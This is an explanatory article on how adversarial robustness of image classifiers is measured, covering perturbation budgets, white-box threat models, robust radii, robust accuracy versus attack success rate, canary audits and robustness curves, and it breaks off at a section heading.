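# Measuring adversarial robustness: misclassification under white-box attack and certified radii

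## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and white-box access

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". They usually measure it either by attacking the model and counting how many test images it then gets wrong, or by proving, image by image, that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. Attacks can overestimate robustness because they can miss harmful alterations, while proofs can underestimate it because they may not cover all the harmless ones.

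An image classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to put it between 0 and 1. The model uses this list to compute one score per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie, and crossing it changes the class the model returns.

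Most published robustness figures come from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly process them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Some early results use MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

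### The findings of 2013

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. For images, it is normally an ordinary picture with a small change, called the perturbation, that leaves the original object recognisable to a person but not to the model. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), such inputs were known for linear spam filters by 2004. The field in its present form dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found a way to produce them with gradients. The gradient of a score is the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes, so an attacker can use it to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

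Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network predict a class of their choosing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists their findings. On ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture or training data. Shallow linear models were also vulnerable, although many readers thought the flaw was specific to deep networks.

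*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy 2017) trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell a handwritten 3 from a 7. The attack altered a 3 step by step, always in the direction that lowered its score, and capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the range available across the whole image. The classifier reliably classified the altered image as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one.

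Biggio and colleagues' second case was a detector of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add keywords to a file but cannot easily remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but this was due to a weakness in the attack. Far from the decision boundary, the networks' score was nearly flat, so the search had no slope to follow. The search worked much better once they added a second term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate ones.

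Adversarial examples remain an open problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images, but 0% when an attack alters the images in ways that would not mislead a person.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

A perturbation, δ, is the list of differences between the altered input and the original. Researchers measure its size with a norm, which turns the list into a single length. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change in the list, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest length the attacker may use.

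An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every colour value in an image, all 3,072 of them on CIFAR-10, up or down by as much as 8 of its 255 steps. Salvatore and colleagues call this the most common CIFAR setting, and papers that leave the values unscaled write the same budget as ε = 8. An attacker can concentrate an ℓ2 budget on a few values or spread it over many. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows a single value to go from 0 to full brightness, or all 3,072 to move by about 4.6 steps each. Papers occasionally use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes (Biggio and colleagues used it for their digits), or the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values have changed.

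Any such budget rests on the assumption that a change this small leaves the picture's true class unchanged. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses three norms while acknowledging that no norm matches human perception exactly. Norms are attractive because anyone can check precisely whether a perturbation stays within the budget.

It is less clear how relevant this is to real attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls norm-bounded perturbations a highly limited model of actual threats. It defends their use because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. However, a model that withstands the small changes can still fail against realistic attacks. NIST describes a case in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that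 a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing an optimal perturbation, and a small norm budget need not cover such changes.

### Threat models and white-box access

A threat model states which changes to the input the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is hardly testable, because an attacker with no limits can always replace the picture with a different one. Critics of a defence must also keep to its threat model. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

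Attacks have two main types of goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the specific wrong class the attacker chose. Every successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is easier, and the standard definition of robust accuracy uses it. In some applications only one kind of error matters. For example, an attacker who writes malware wants the detector to classify it as harmless.

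An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box access. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) gives the usual definition of white-box access. The attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters (the weights), loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), gradients and any defence it uses, but cannot touch the training data or change the weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the scores, or only the predicted class. NIST calls everything in between gray-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

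Robustness evaluations need a reason to assume white-box access, because few real attackers have it. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. The defender may still keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. Fresh random noise for each prediction meets both conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because anyone who compares the observed output with the expected one can subtract it. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, while the reverse does not follow. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement.

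Hiding the weights may not protect a model much. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker only 100 files and the target detector's labels for them. The attacker trained a substitute detector on these, attacked it and sent the resulting files to the real detector. This worked only slightly less often than an attack with full knowledge.

The gap can be much wider for networks that have had adversarial training, the most common defence. Developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. In symbols, they look for the weights that minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), where L is the loss, y is the correct label and the maximum is taken over every δ within the budget. The method requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

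Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way and attacked it at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with different degrees of access. Their figures make it possible to hold the attack fixed, at seven gradient steps, and vary only the model on which the attacker computes the perturbation:

| Where the attacker computes the perturbation | Share of test images still classified correctly |
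|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| On an ordinarily trained copy of the network | 86.0% |
| On an adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| On the network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |

With twenty steps instead of seven, accuracy under white-box attack fell to 45.8%. A tester who had tried only the ordinarily trained copy would have concluded that attacks barely affected the network.

### The robust radius

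A fixed budget gives a yes-or-no question about each image. A finer question is how far the image lies from trouble. The robust radius of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

r*(x) = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) },

where F(x) is the class that the model returns and x′ ranges over all permitted inputs. The infimum, "inf", is the largest number that none of these distances falls below. It replaces the more familiar minimum because the nearest differently classified point may not exist: the model may keep its answer exactly on the boundary and change it only beyond. The radius depends on the norm, so the same image has one ℓ∞ radius and another ℓ2 radius. The definition does not mention the true class, and a picture that the model already gets wrong has a robust radius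 too.

An attack gives an upper bound on this radius. If the attacker finds a differently classified input at distance 0.5, the radius is at most 0.5, and a better search may lower that bound. A proof gives a lower bound. If it shows that no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the class, the radius is at least 0.2. The exact value is usually impractical to compute for a neural network because finding it means searching every direction in thousands of dimensions. Random testing is no substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

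Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed the DeepFool attack to estimate the radius, and their results give an idea of how loose the upper bounds are. The attack replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. On one small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 3.0% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 3.9% for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believe that their perturbations are close to minimal, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the smallest one.

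### A case with an exact answer

The exact radius is easy to compute for a linear classifier. In this example, there are two classes, and each input has two coordinates that can be any real numbers. The model computes the score f(x) = w·x + b with weights w = (3, 4) and b = 0, and returns the first class if the score is zero or more and the second class if it is negative. The score corresponds to the difference between two logits. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. For the input x = (1, 0.5), the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, so the model returns the first class.

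A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which can lower it by at most ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, the new score is at least 5 − 5‖δ‖₂, which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below 1. This proves a lower bound of 1 on the robust radius. For the upper bound, the attacker moves straight towards the line, against the direction of w, by δ = (−0.6, −0.8). This perturbation has length 1 and leads to (0.4, −0.3), where the score is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Any further step in the same direction changes the class. The two bounds match, so the ℓ2 robust radius is 5/5 = 1.

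Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change both coordinates by the full budget ε at once, which lowers the score by as much as 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 5/7, so the ℓ∞ robust radius is about 0.71. In general, the ℓ₂ radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ and the ℓ∞ radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sum grows with the number of inputs, which helps explain why changes too faint to see can matter so much in images. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and weights with an average absolute value of 1, a shift of 8/255 in every input can move the score by about 96.

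Because the exact radius is known to be 1, the example also shows what weaker methods miss. An attacker who changes only the second coordinate must change it by 5/4 to bring the score down to zero, and so reports an ℓ2 distance of 1.25. A correct but loose proof might use the fact that neither coordinate can change by more than ‖δ‖₂, so the score can fall by at most 7‖δ‖₂. This proof covers perturbations only up to 5/7, or about 0.71, because it allows both coordinates their largest change at once, which no perturbation of that ℓ2 length can achieve. Both results are correct, and the true radius lies between them. The proof therefore cannot confirm that the classifier is robust at this input for a budget of 0.9, and the attack misses the adversarial examples that exist at a budget of 1.1.

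## What robust accuracy and attack success rate count

The robust radius describes a single image, but published results usually give one percentage for a whole test set. Researchers fix a perturbation budget, decide whether the model passes on each image, and average the results. The same attack on the same model can yield quite different percentages, depending on which images are included and what counts as a pass.

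### The formulas

Suppose a test set has n images. Image i is xᵢ, its correct label is yᵢ, and the model returns the class F(xᵢ). The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right, is then

A₀ = (1/n) Σ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

True robust accuracy replaces each term with its worst value within the budget:

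A(ε) = (1/n) Σ min 1[F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The minimum is 0 if any permitted perturbation causes an error. A perturbation of zero (δ = 0) is permitted, so an image that the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as 0, and true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) defines the complementary quantity, adversarial risk, as the expected share of inputs that an adversary can turn into errors.

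Nobody can usually compute that minimum for a neural network, so testers run an attack, which returns one perturbation δᵢ for each image. Empirical robust accuracy is

Â(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and F(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ].

The misclassification rate under attack is 1 − Â(ε). The attack success rate leaves out the images that the model already got wrong:

S(ε) = (A₀ − Â(ε)) / A₀ = 1 − Â(ε)/A₀.

Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because the attack checks only some of the permitted perturbations. If δᵢ causes an error, which anyone can check by running the model on xᵢ + δᵢ, the image is vulnerable, but if it doesn't, another permitted perturbation still might. For example, the one-coordinate attack on the linear classifier in the previous section fails at a budget of 1.1, so the input would wrongly count as robust.

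### Which images are in the denominator

Jung and Szyller trained a CIFAR-10 network using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method and attacked it with 20 gradient steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It had 84.22% clean accuracy and 49.43% empirical robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the network classified 8,422 correctly before the attack and 4,943 after it. The attack caused 3,479 new misclassifications, and the network had already misclassified the other 1,578 images before the attack.

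The misclassification rate under attack is (3,479 + 1,578)/10,000, or 50.57%. The attack success rate is 3,479/8,422, or 41.31%, which equals 1 − 49.43/84.22. Dividing the 3,479 successfully attacked images by the whole test set gives a third figure for the same experiment, 34.79%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly. Some count any change of class as an adversarial example, even if the model was already wrong.

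Models with similar attack success rates can differ widely in robust accuracy. Two other networks in Jung and Szyller's study had attack success rates of 35.2% and 35.5%, but robust accuracies of 37.15% and 52.72%. The robust accuracies differed because the first network classified only 56.98% of the unaltered images correctly and the second 81.73%.

A classifier that returns "cat" for every picture is the extreme case. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its 10 classes, so the classifier's clean accuracy is 10%. No perturbation can change its answer, so its attack success rate is 0% at every budget and the robust radius of every input is infinite. By those two measures it is perfectly robust, though it is useless. Robust accuracy is a better measure here because it is 10%, the same as clean accuracy.

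A milder version of this occurs in practice. Jung and Szyller also tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that makes it easier to prove bounds on a network's outputs. The attack succeeded on only 14.80% of the images this network had classified correctly, compared with 41.31% for the adversarially trained network. But the CROWN-IBP network's clean accuracy was 35.94%, so it still classified only about 30.6% of all test images correctly after the attack, far fewer than the adversarially trained network's 49.43%.

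### Targeted attacks and refusals

A targeted attack with one target per image usually has a lower success rate than an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted rate corresponds to trying all nine wrong classes and counting an image as broken if any of them works. Jung and Szyller describe their 41.31% attack success rate in one place as targeted, but it is exactly the rate their untargeted robust accuracy implies, so it seems safe to read it as untargeted.

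Some models can also refuse to answer, and then the simple relation between the two measures no longer holds. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. Under attack, it gets 50 of those 80 right, gives a wrong class for 12 and refuses to classify 18. Its robust accuracy is 50%, since a refusal is not a correct answer. The attack success rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, if refusals count as successes for the attacker, and 12/80, or 15%, if they do not. Jung and Szyller do not count refusals as successes for the models in their study that can refuse.

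Whether a refusal should count as a successful attack depends on the application, since a refusal may be harmless in a photo library but dangerous in a car. In either case, the model must not refuse too many ordinary images. If refusals don't count, a model that refuses every image has an attack success rate of 0%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how clean accuracy falls as the threshold for refusing becomes stricter. They add that some applications can tolerate refusals of adversarial inputs but not of noisy ones.

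### Several attacks on one image

Testers often run several attacks, because an image that survives one may fall to another. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains how to combine them. An image counts as broken if any attack breaks it, and only then does the tester average over images:

Â(ε) = (1/n) Σ min 1[F(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all attacks a.

Here a(xᵢ) is the image that attack a produces from xᵢ, and leaving the image unaltered counts as one of the attacks. Many papers had instead computed an error rate for each attack and reported the highest. Goodfellow's example has two images and two attacks, and each attack makes the model misclassify a different image. The highest error rate is therefore 50%, but an attacker who can choose an attack for each image gets both misclassified. With n images and n attacks that each work on a different image, the highest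 single error rate is 1/n, while the combined rate is 100%.

In practice, combining attacks usually lowers robust accuracy only slightly below what the strongest single attack gives. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that has become the standard for ranking defended models. For one CIFAR-10 network, the four attacks individually gave robust accuracies of 61.74%, 59.54%, 60.12% and 66.63%, and together they gave 59.53%. Across six of the networks in the paper's results, the combined figure was between 0.01 and 0.24 points lower than the strongest single attack's. Including a strong attack matters much more, because a tester who ran only the weakest of the four would have overstated the first network's robust accuracy by about seven points.

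Combining attacks this way assumes the attacker can try them all before committing to one. This is normally realistic with white-box access, because the attacker can test them on a private copy of the model. Goodfellow mentions an exception, an attacker who does not know the starting image in advance and has little time to alter it. If the model adds random noise to its predictions, an altered image that fools it once may not do so again, so the attacker should choose the one that does best over several runs.

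### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might meet, so even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty. If a share p of n independently drawn images survives, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a robust accuracy near 50%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
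| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ± 3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | ± 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ± 1.0 point |

Testing on more images reduces sampling error, which can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low. It does not correct for adversarial examples that the attack misses, which can only make the measured accuracy too high.

When a tester uses both a weaker attack and fewer images, their effects on robust accuracy are hard to separate. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) evaluated CIFAR models on a fixed quarter of the test images, with 40 attack steps instead of AutoAttack's usual 100 and without one of its four attacks. The robust accuracies were about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that survive the shorter attack, which is plausible, but the choice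 of images could also explain it. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, the score on a random quarter of the test set will be within about 1.6 points of the full-set score in 95% of draws. Wang used the same images for every model, so an unusually easy selection would have raised all the scores.

Comparing two models on the same images removes much of this error, because an easy sample raises both scores. The remaining uncertainty comes from the images on which the models disagree. Wang's smallest reported improvement on CIFAR-100 is 0.4 points, or about 10 of 2,500 images. If the new model was right on 60 images that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 50 that the old one got right, the standard error of the difference would be about √110, or 10.5 images, and the improvement could easily be chance. Wang's largest improvement, 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, is about 140 images and much harder to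 attribute to chance.

Robust accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training. Jung and Szyller adversarially trained one of their networks three times with different seeds, and its robust accuracy ranged from 51.01% to 51.31%. Some papers claim improvements as small as this difference.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust accuracy doesn't measure how much a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. A model with 50% robust accuracy might classify 55% or 95% of unaltered images correctly. Most robustness papers report clean accuracy, but Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that they rarely say what an undefended model would achieve. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with undefended ones. The last column below uses only the 90 models for which an undefended network of exactly the same architecture had a published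 accuracy.

| Test set and budget | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy to the same architecture, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points (10 models) |
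| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points (30 models) |

The gaps are wider when the defended models are compared with the best ordinary model of any architecture, ranging from 7.71 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget to 29.47 points on CIFAR-100. Those gaps also include the benefit of a better architecture, so the table gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. That estimate is still approximate because the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections, whose training recipes can differ from those of the defended models.

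Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often someone attacks the model. Suppose a share q of its inputs are adversarial. The overall accuracy is then (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. Jung and Szyller's adversarially trained network is a ResNet-18, for which Bunzel gives an ordinary clean accuracy of 93.02%. If the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, as the one that Salvatore and colleagues tested did, the two are equally accurate when

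93.02(1 − q) = 84.22(1 − q) + 49.43q,

which gives q ≈ 0.15. Below that, the undefended network makes fewer errors overall. Errors do not all cost the same, of course, and one that an attacker chose may do far more harm than a random one, which would make the defence worthwhile at a lower share. Carlini and colleagues make the same point in general terms: if attacks are rare and the errors they cause are cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

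### Differences between classes

Robust accuracy takes the worst case around each image, then averages over all images. An average of 50% could mean 50% for every class, or 90% for trucks and 10% for cats. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy differed between classes by more than 30 percentage points.

Shah and colleagues examine such differences without running attacks. Their study builds on *GREAT Score* (2023), which estimates a model's overall robustness from its confidence on generated images. An image scores zero if the model misclassifies it. Otherwise, its score is about 1.25 times the gap between the model's confidence in the correct class and in the next most likely one. The score is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to an error. Shah and colleagues average it separately for each class.

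Among 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the weakest class was "cat" in 13 and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest in ten. In the model with the highest robust accuracy, automobiles scored 0.616 and cats 0.283. Shah and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the images, since cats and dogs look alike and the pattern appears in models trained in different ways. Of the five ImageNet models, two had at least one class with a score of 0.000. A class scores this low only if the model misclassifies nearly all of its images or is barely confident in the right answer, so the score may reflect poor clean accuracy as much as a lack of robustness.

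These scores differ from robust accuracies and depend heavily on how confident a model tends to be. Two of the CIFAR-10 models have similar robust accuracies on the leaderboard, 73.66% and 72.91%, but average scores of 0.105 and 0.488. This weakens the study's conclusion that more robust models treat classes less equally. Shah and colleagues base it on the difference between the highest and lowest class scores, which cannot be large if all the scores are small. They also report a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average score, and it tends to show the opposite. It is 0.105 for the CIFAR-10 model with the highest average score and 0.327 for one with an average of 0.126. The finding that cats are harder to protect than cars looks much better supported than the claim that robustness increases inequality.

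### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller audit models for weak spots that an average can hide. They borrow an idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records called canaries in the training data and check what the trained model reveals about them. Their canaries are training images with deliberately false labels.

To choose the canaries, they first train a reference model on the original data. For each image they compute the margin m(x), the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and then

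s(x) = m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁.

The second term uses the margin's gradient, ∇m(x), to estimate how much an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε could lower the margin, just as ε‖w‖₁ did for the linear classifier. A low score means that the decision boundary is probably within the attacker's reach. Jung and Szyller take the images with the lowest scores, 500 of the 50,000 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, and replace each one's label with the class the reference model ranks second, leaving the images unchanged.

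They then train the defended model as usual and check which canaries it assigns to the false class. On those canaries, they run a 20-step targeted attack toward the original, correct class. The recovery rate is the share of these attacks that succeed within the budget. The table shows the results with 1% canaries, next to the ordinary attack success rate on test images. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and MART puts more weight on images that the model gets wrong. Randomised smoothing classifies an image by a majority vote over noisy copies of it and, like CROWN-IBP, gives a certified radius for each image.

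| Defence | Attack success on test images | Canaries with the false label learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 8.25% | 46.80% | 26.92% | 12.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.25% | 32.80% | 31.71% | 10.4% |

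On an adversarially trained network, the attack recovered 307 (91.10%) of the 337 canaries whose false label the network had learned, and 61.13% with half the budget, 4/255. The network's robust accuracy on the test set was 51.31%, slightly higher than when trained without canaries. The recovery rate varied little between training runs, from 88.45% to 91.10% over three seeds, and recovery was also common on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

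Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit reveals differences between defences that robust accuracy does not show, since recovery rates vary far more than attack success rates. But adversarial training looks much weaker than TRADES only when the denominator is the learned canaries, of which 91% are recovered for adversarial training and 64% for TRADES. As a share of all 500 canaries, the figures are 61% and 63%. The model learned almost every false label with TRADES but failed to learn a third of them with adversarial training, so the recovery rates among learned canaries are measured on different selections of images.

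No attack recovered a canary within its certified radius, as a valid proof implies. The radii were much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images, averaging 0.061 against 0.449 for randomised smoothing (ℓ2 norm) and 0.0090 against 0.0459 for CROWN-IBP (ℓ∞ norm). About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero, and so no guarantee.

### Weak defence or weakly learned label

A recovered canary proves that the model's answer for that image is unstable within the budget. This may not be a failure of the defence, because the attack turns a wrong answer into a right one. The high recovery rate might only mean that the model never learned the false label firmly.

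Two of Jung and Szyller's experiments help to decide this. In the first, they paired each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar score s(x), and left that image's label unchanged. The adversarially trained network still assigned 23.80% of these control images to the reference model's second choice. The attack restored the correct class for 99.16% of them, at an average distance of 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. So images like these are easy to recover even without a planted label. Jung and Szyller take this to mean that the weak spots already exist in the data, and that the false labels only make them common enough to measure.

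The other experiment varied the number of copies of each canary in the training set. With ten copies, the network predicted 60.2% of the false labels, compared with 17.0% when it was trained without the canaries. The recovery rate fell from 65.88% to 35.88%, so false labels were harder to undo when the network had learned them more firmly. A single copy, as in the main audit, left the recovery rate almost unchanged at 65.60%, which suggests that one false label does little to move the decision boundary away from the image.

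Tao and colleagues give another reason not to read the recovery rate as an attack success rate. They studied what they call hypocritical examples, which are misclassified inputs perturbed so that the model classifies them correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.4% clean accuracy reached 100% accuracy on such images, and so did a network with 9.8% clean accuracy that was trained on mostly wrong labels. For adversarially trained models, they found it much easier to push images towards the correct class than to push correctly classified images towards a chosen wrong one. A gap between the recovery rate and the attack success rate is therefore expected even without canaries.

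The 91.10% and 36.82% figures also cover different kinds of images. The canaries are training images that Jung and Szyller picked for being close to the boundary, while the attack success rate covers all the test images that the model classifies correctly. The audit is good evidence that robust radii are very uneven and that some are tiny, but weak evidence that attackers could cause more errors than the robust accuracy indicates. A more direct test would be to attack the control images that the model classifies correctly and count how many it then gets wrong.

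## How the result depends on the perturbation budget

A robust accuracy of 50% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 leaves open what happens at 4/255 or 16/255. The robust radius, r*(x), connects the different budgets. A correctly classified image is robust at every budget below its radius and at none above it. (If the two are equal, the outcome depends on which class the model returns exactly on the boundary.) True robust accuracy is therefore the share of images that the model gets right and whose radius exceeds the budget:

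A(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and r*(xᵢ) > ε].

A(ε) starts at the clean accuracy, drops by 1/n whenever ε passes the radius of a correctly classified image, and never rises. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed studying robustness as a function of ε and called the graph a robustness curve. A published robust accuracy is one point on that curve.

### Two models that swap places

Suppose model A classifies 80% of images correctly, each with a robust radius of 6/255, and gets the rest wrong. Model B classifies every image correctly, with a radius of 12/255 on half of them and 2/255 on the other half.

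| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 80% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 50% |

Model B is more robust than model A at a budget of 1/255, less robust at 4/255, and more robust again at 8/255. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that such reversals can follow any pattern. For any two finite lists of budgets with no entry in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust than the second at every budget on one list and less robust at every budget on the other.

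### Estimating the whole curve

An attack with a fixed budget yields one point of the curve. A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error and returns its length, dᵢ. Because dᵢ is never smaller than the robust radius, the share of images with dᵢ > ε is an upper bound on A(ε) for every ε. The tester runs the attack once and then, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, counts the adversarial examples whose perturbations fit within each budget.

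Fixed-budget attacks can also produce a curve, but the tester has to repeat them at each budget or search for the smallest successful budget for each image. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker with an unlimited budget can always succeed, so a curve that levels off above zero usually means the tester applied the attack incorrectly.

Curves for real models cross too. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and different training methods. Their error rates translate into these robust accuracies:

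| Training method | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide-margin training plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide-margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, although it is last by only one point, which could be chance. Compared with training on a provable bound, it leads by 5 points at 1/255 and trails by 19 at 8/255, a reversal too large to be chance.

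In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) estimated the curves of 30 defended models with an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, using 1,000 test images for each model. They also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. Seventeen of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the ℓ2 budget varied, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two as the ℓ∞ budget varied. Some of this movement means little, because the ranking approaches a ranking by clean accuracy at very small budgets, and almost every model's accuracy is close to zero at large ones. The differences between neighbouring models are also often smaller than the sampling error. At 8/255, for example, the top three CIFAR-10 models still classified 67.9%, 67.8% and 66.7% of the images correctly under attack.

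Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. This area equals the average distance at which the attacks succeed, with already misclassified images counting as zero. In the example above, it is 0.8 × 6/255 = 4.8/255 for model A and 7/255 for model B. They divide each model's area by that of an imaginary model whose distance for each image is the largest found on any of the real models. The model with 66.7% at 8/255 ranks first on this index with 87.7%. The two models that beat it at 8/255 score 83.8% and 83.7%.

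The index removes the need to choose a budget, but it weights all budgets equally, up to the point where even the imaginary model fails on every image. Model A is the better choice for someone worried about perturbations of 4/255, even though its area is smaller. Scionis and colleagues accept this limitation and advise also looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application.

### The choice of 8/255

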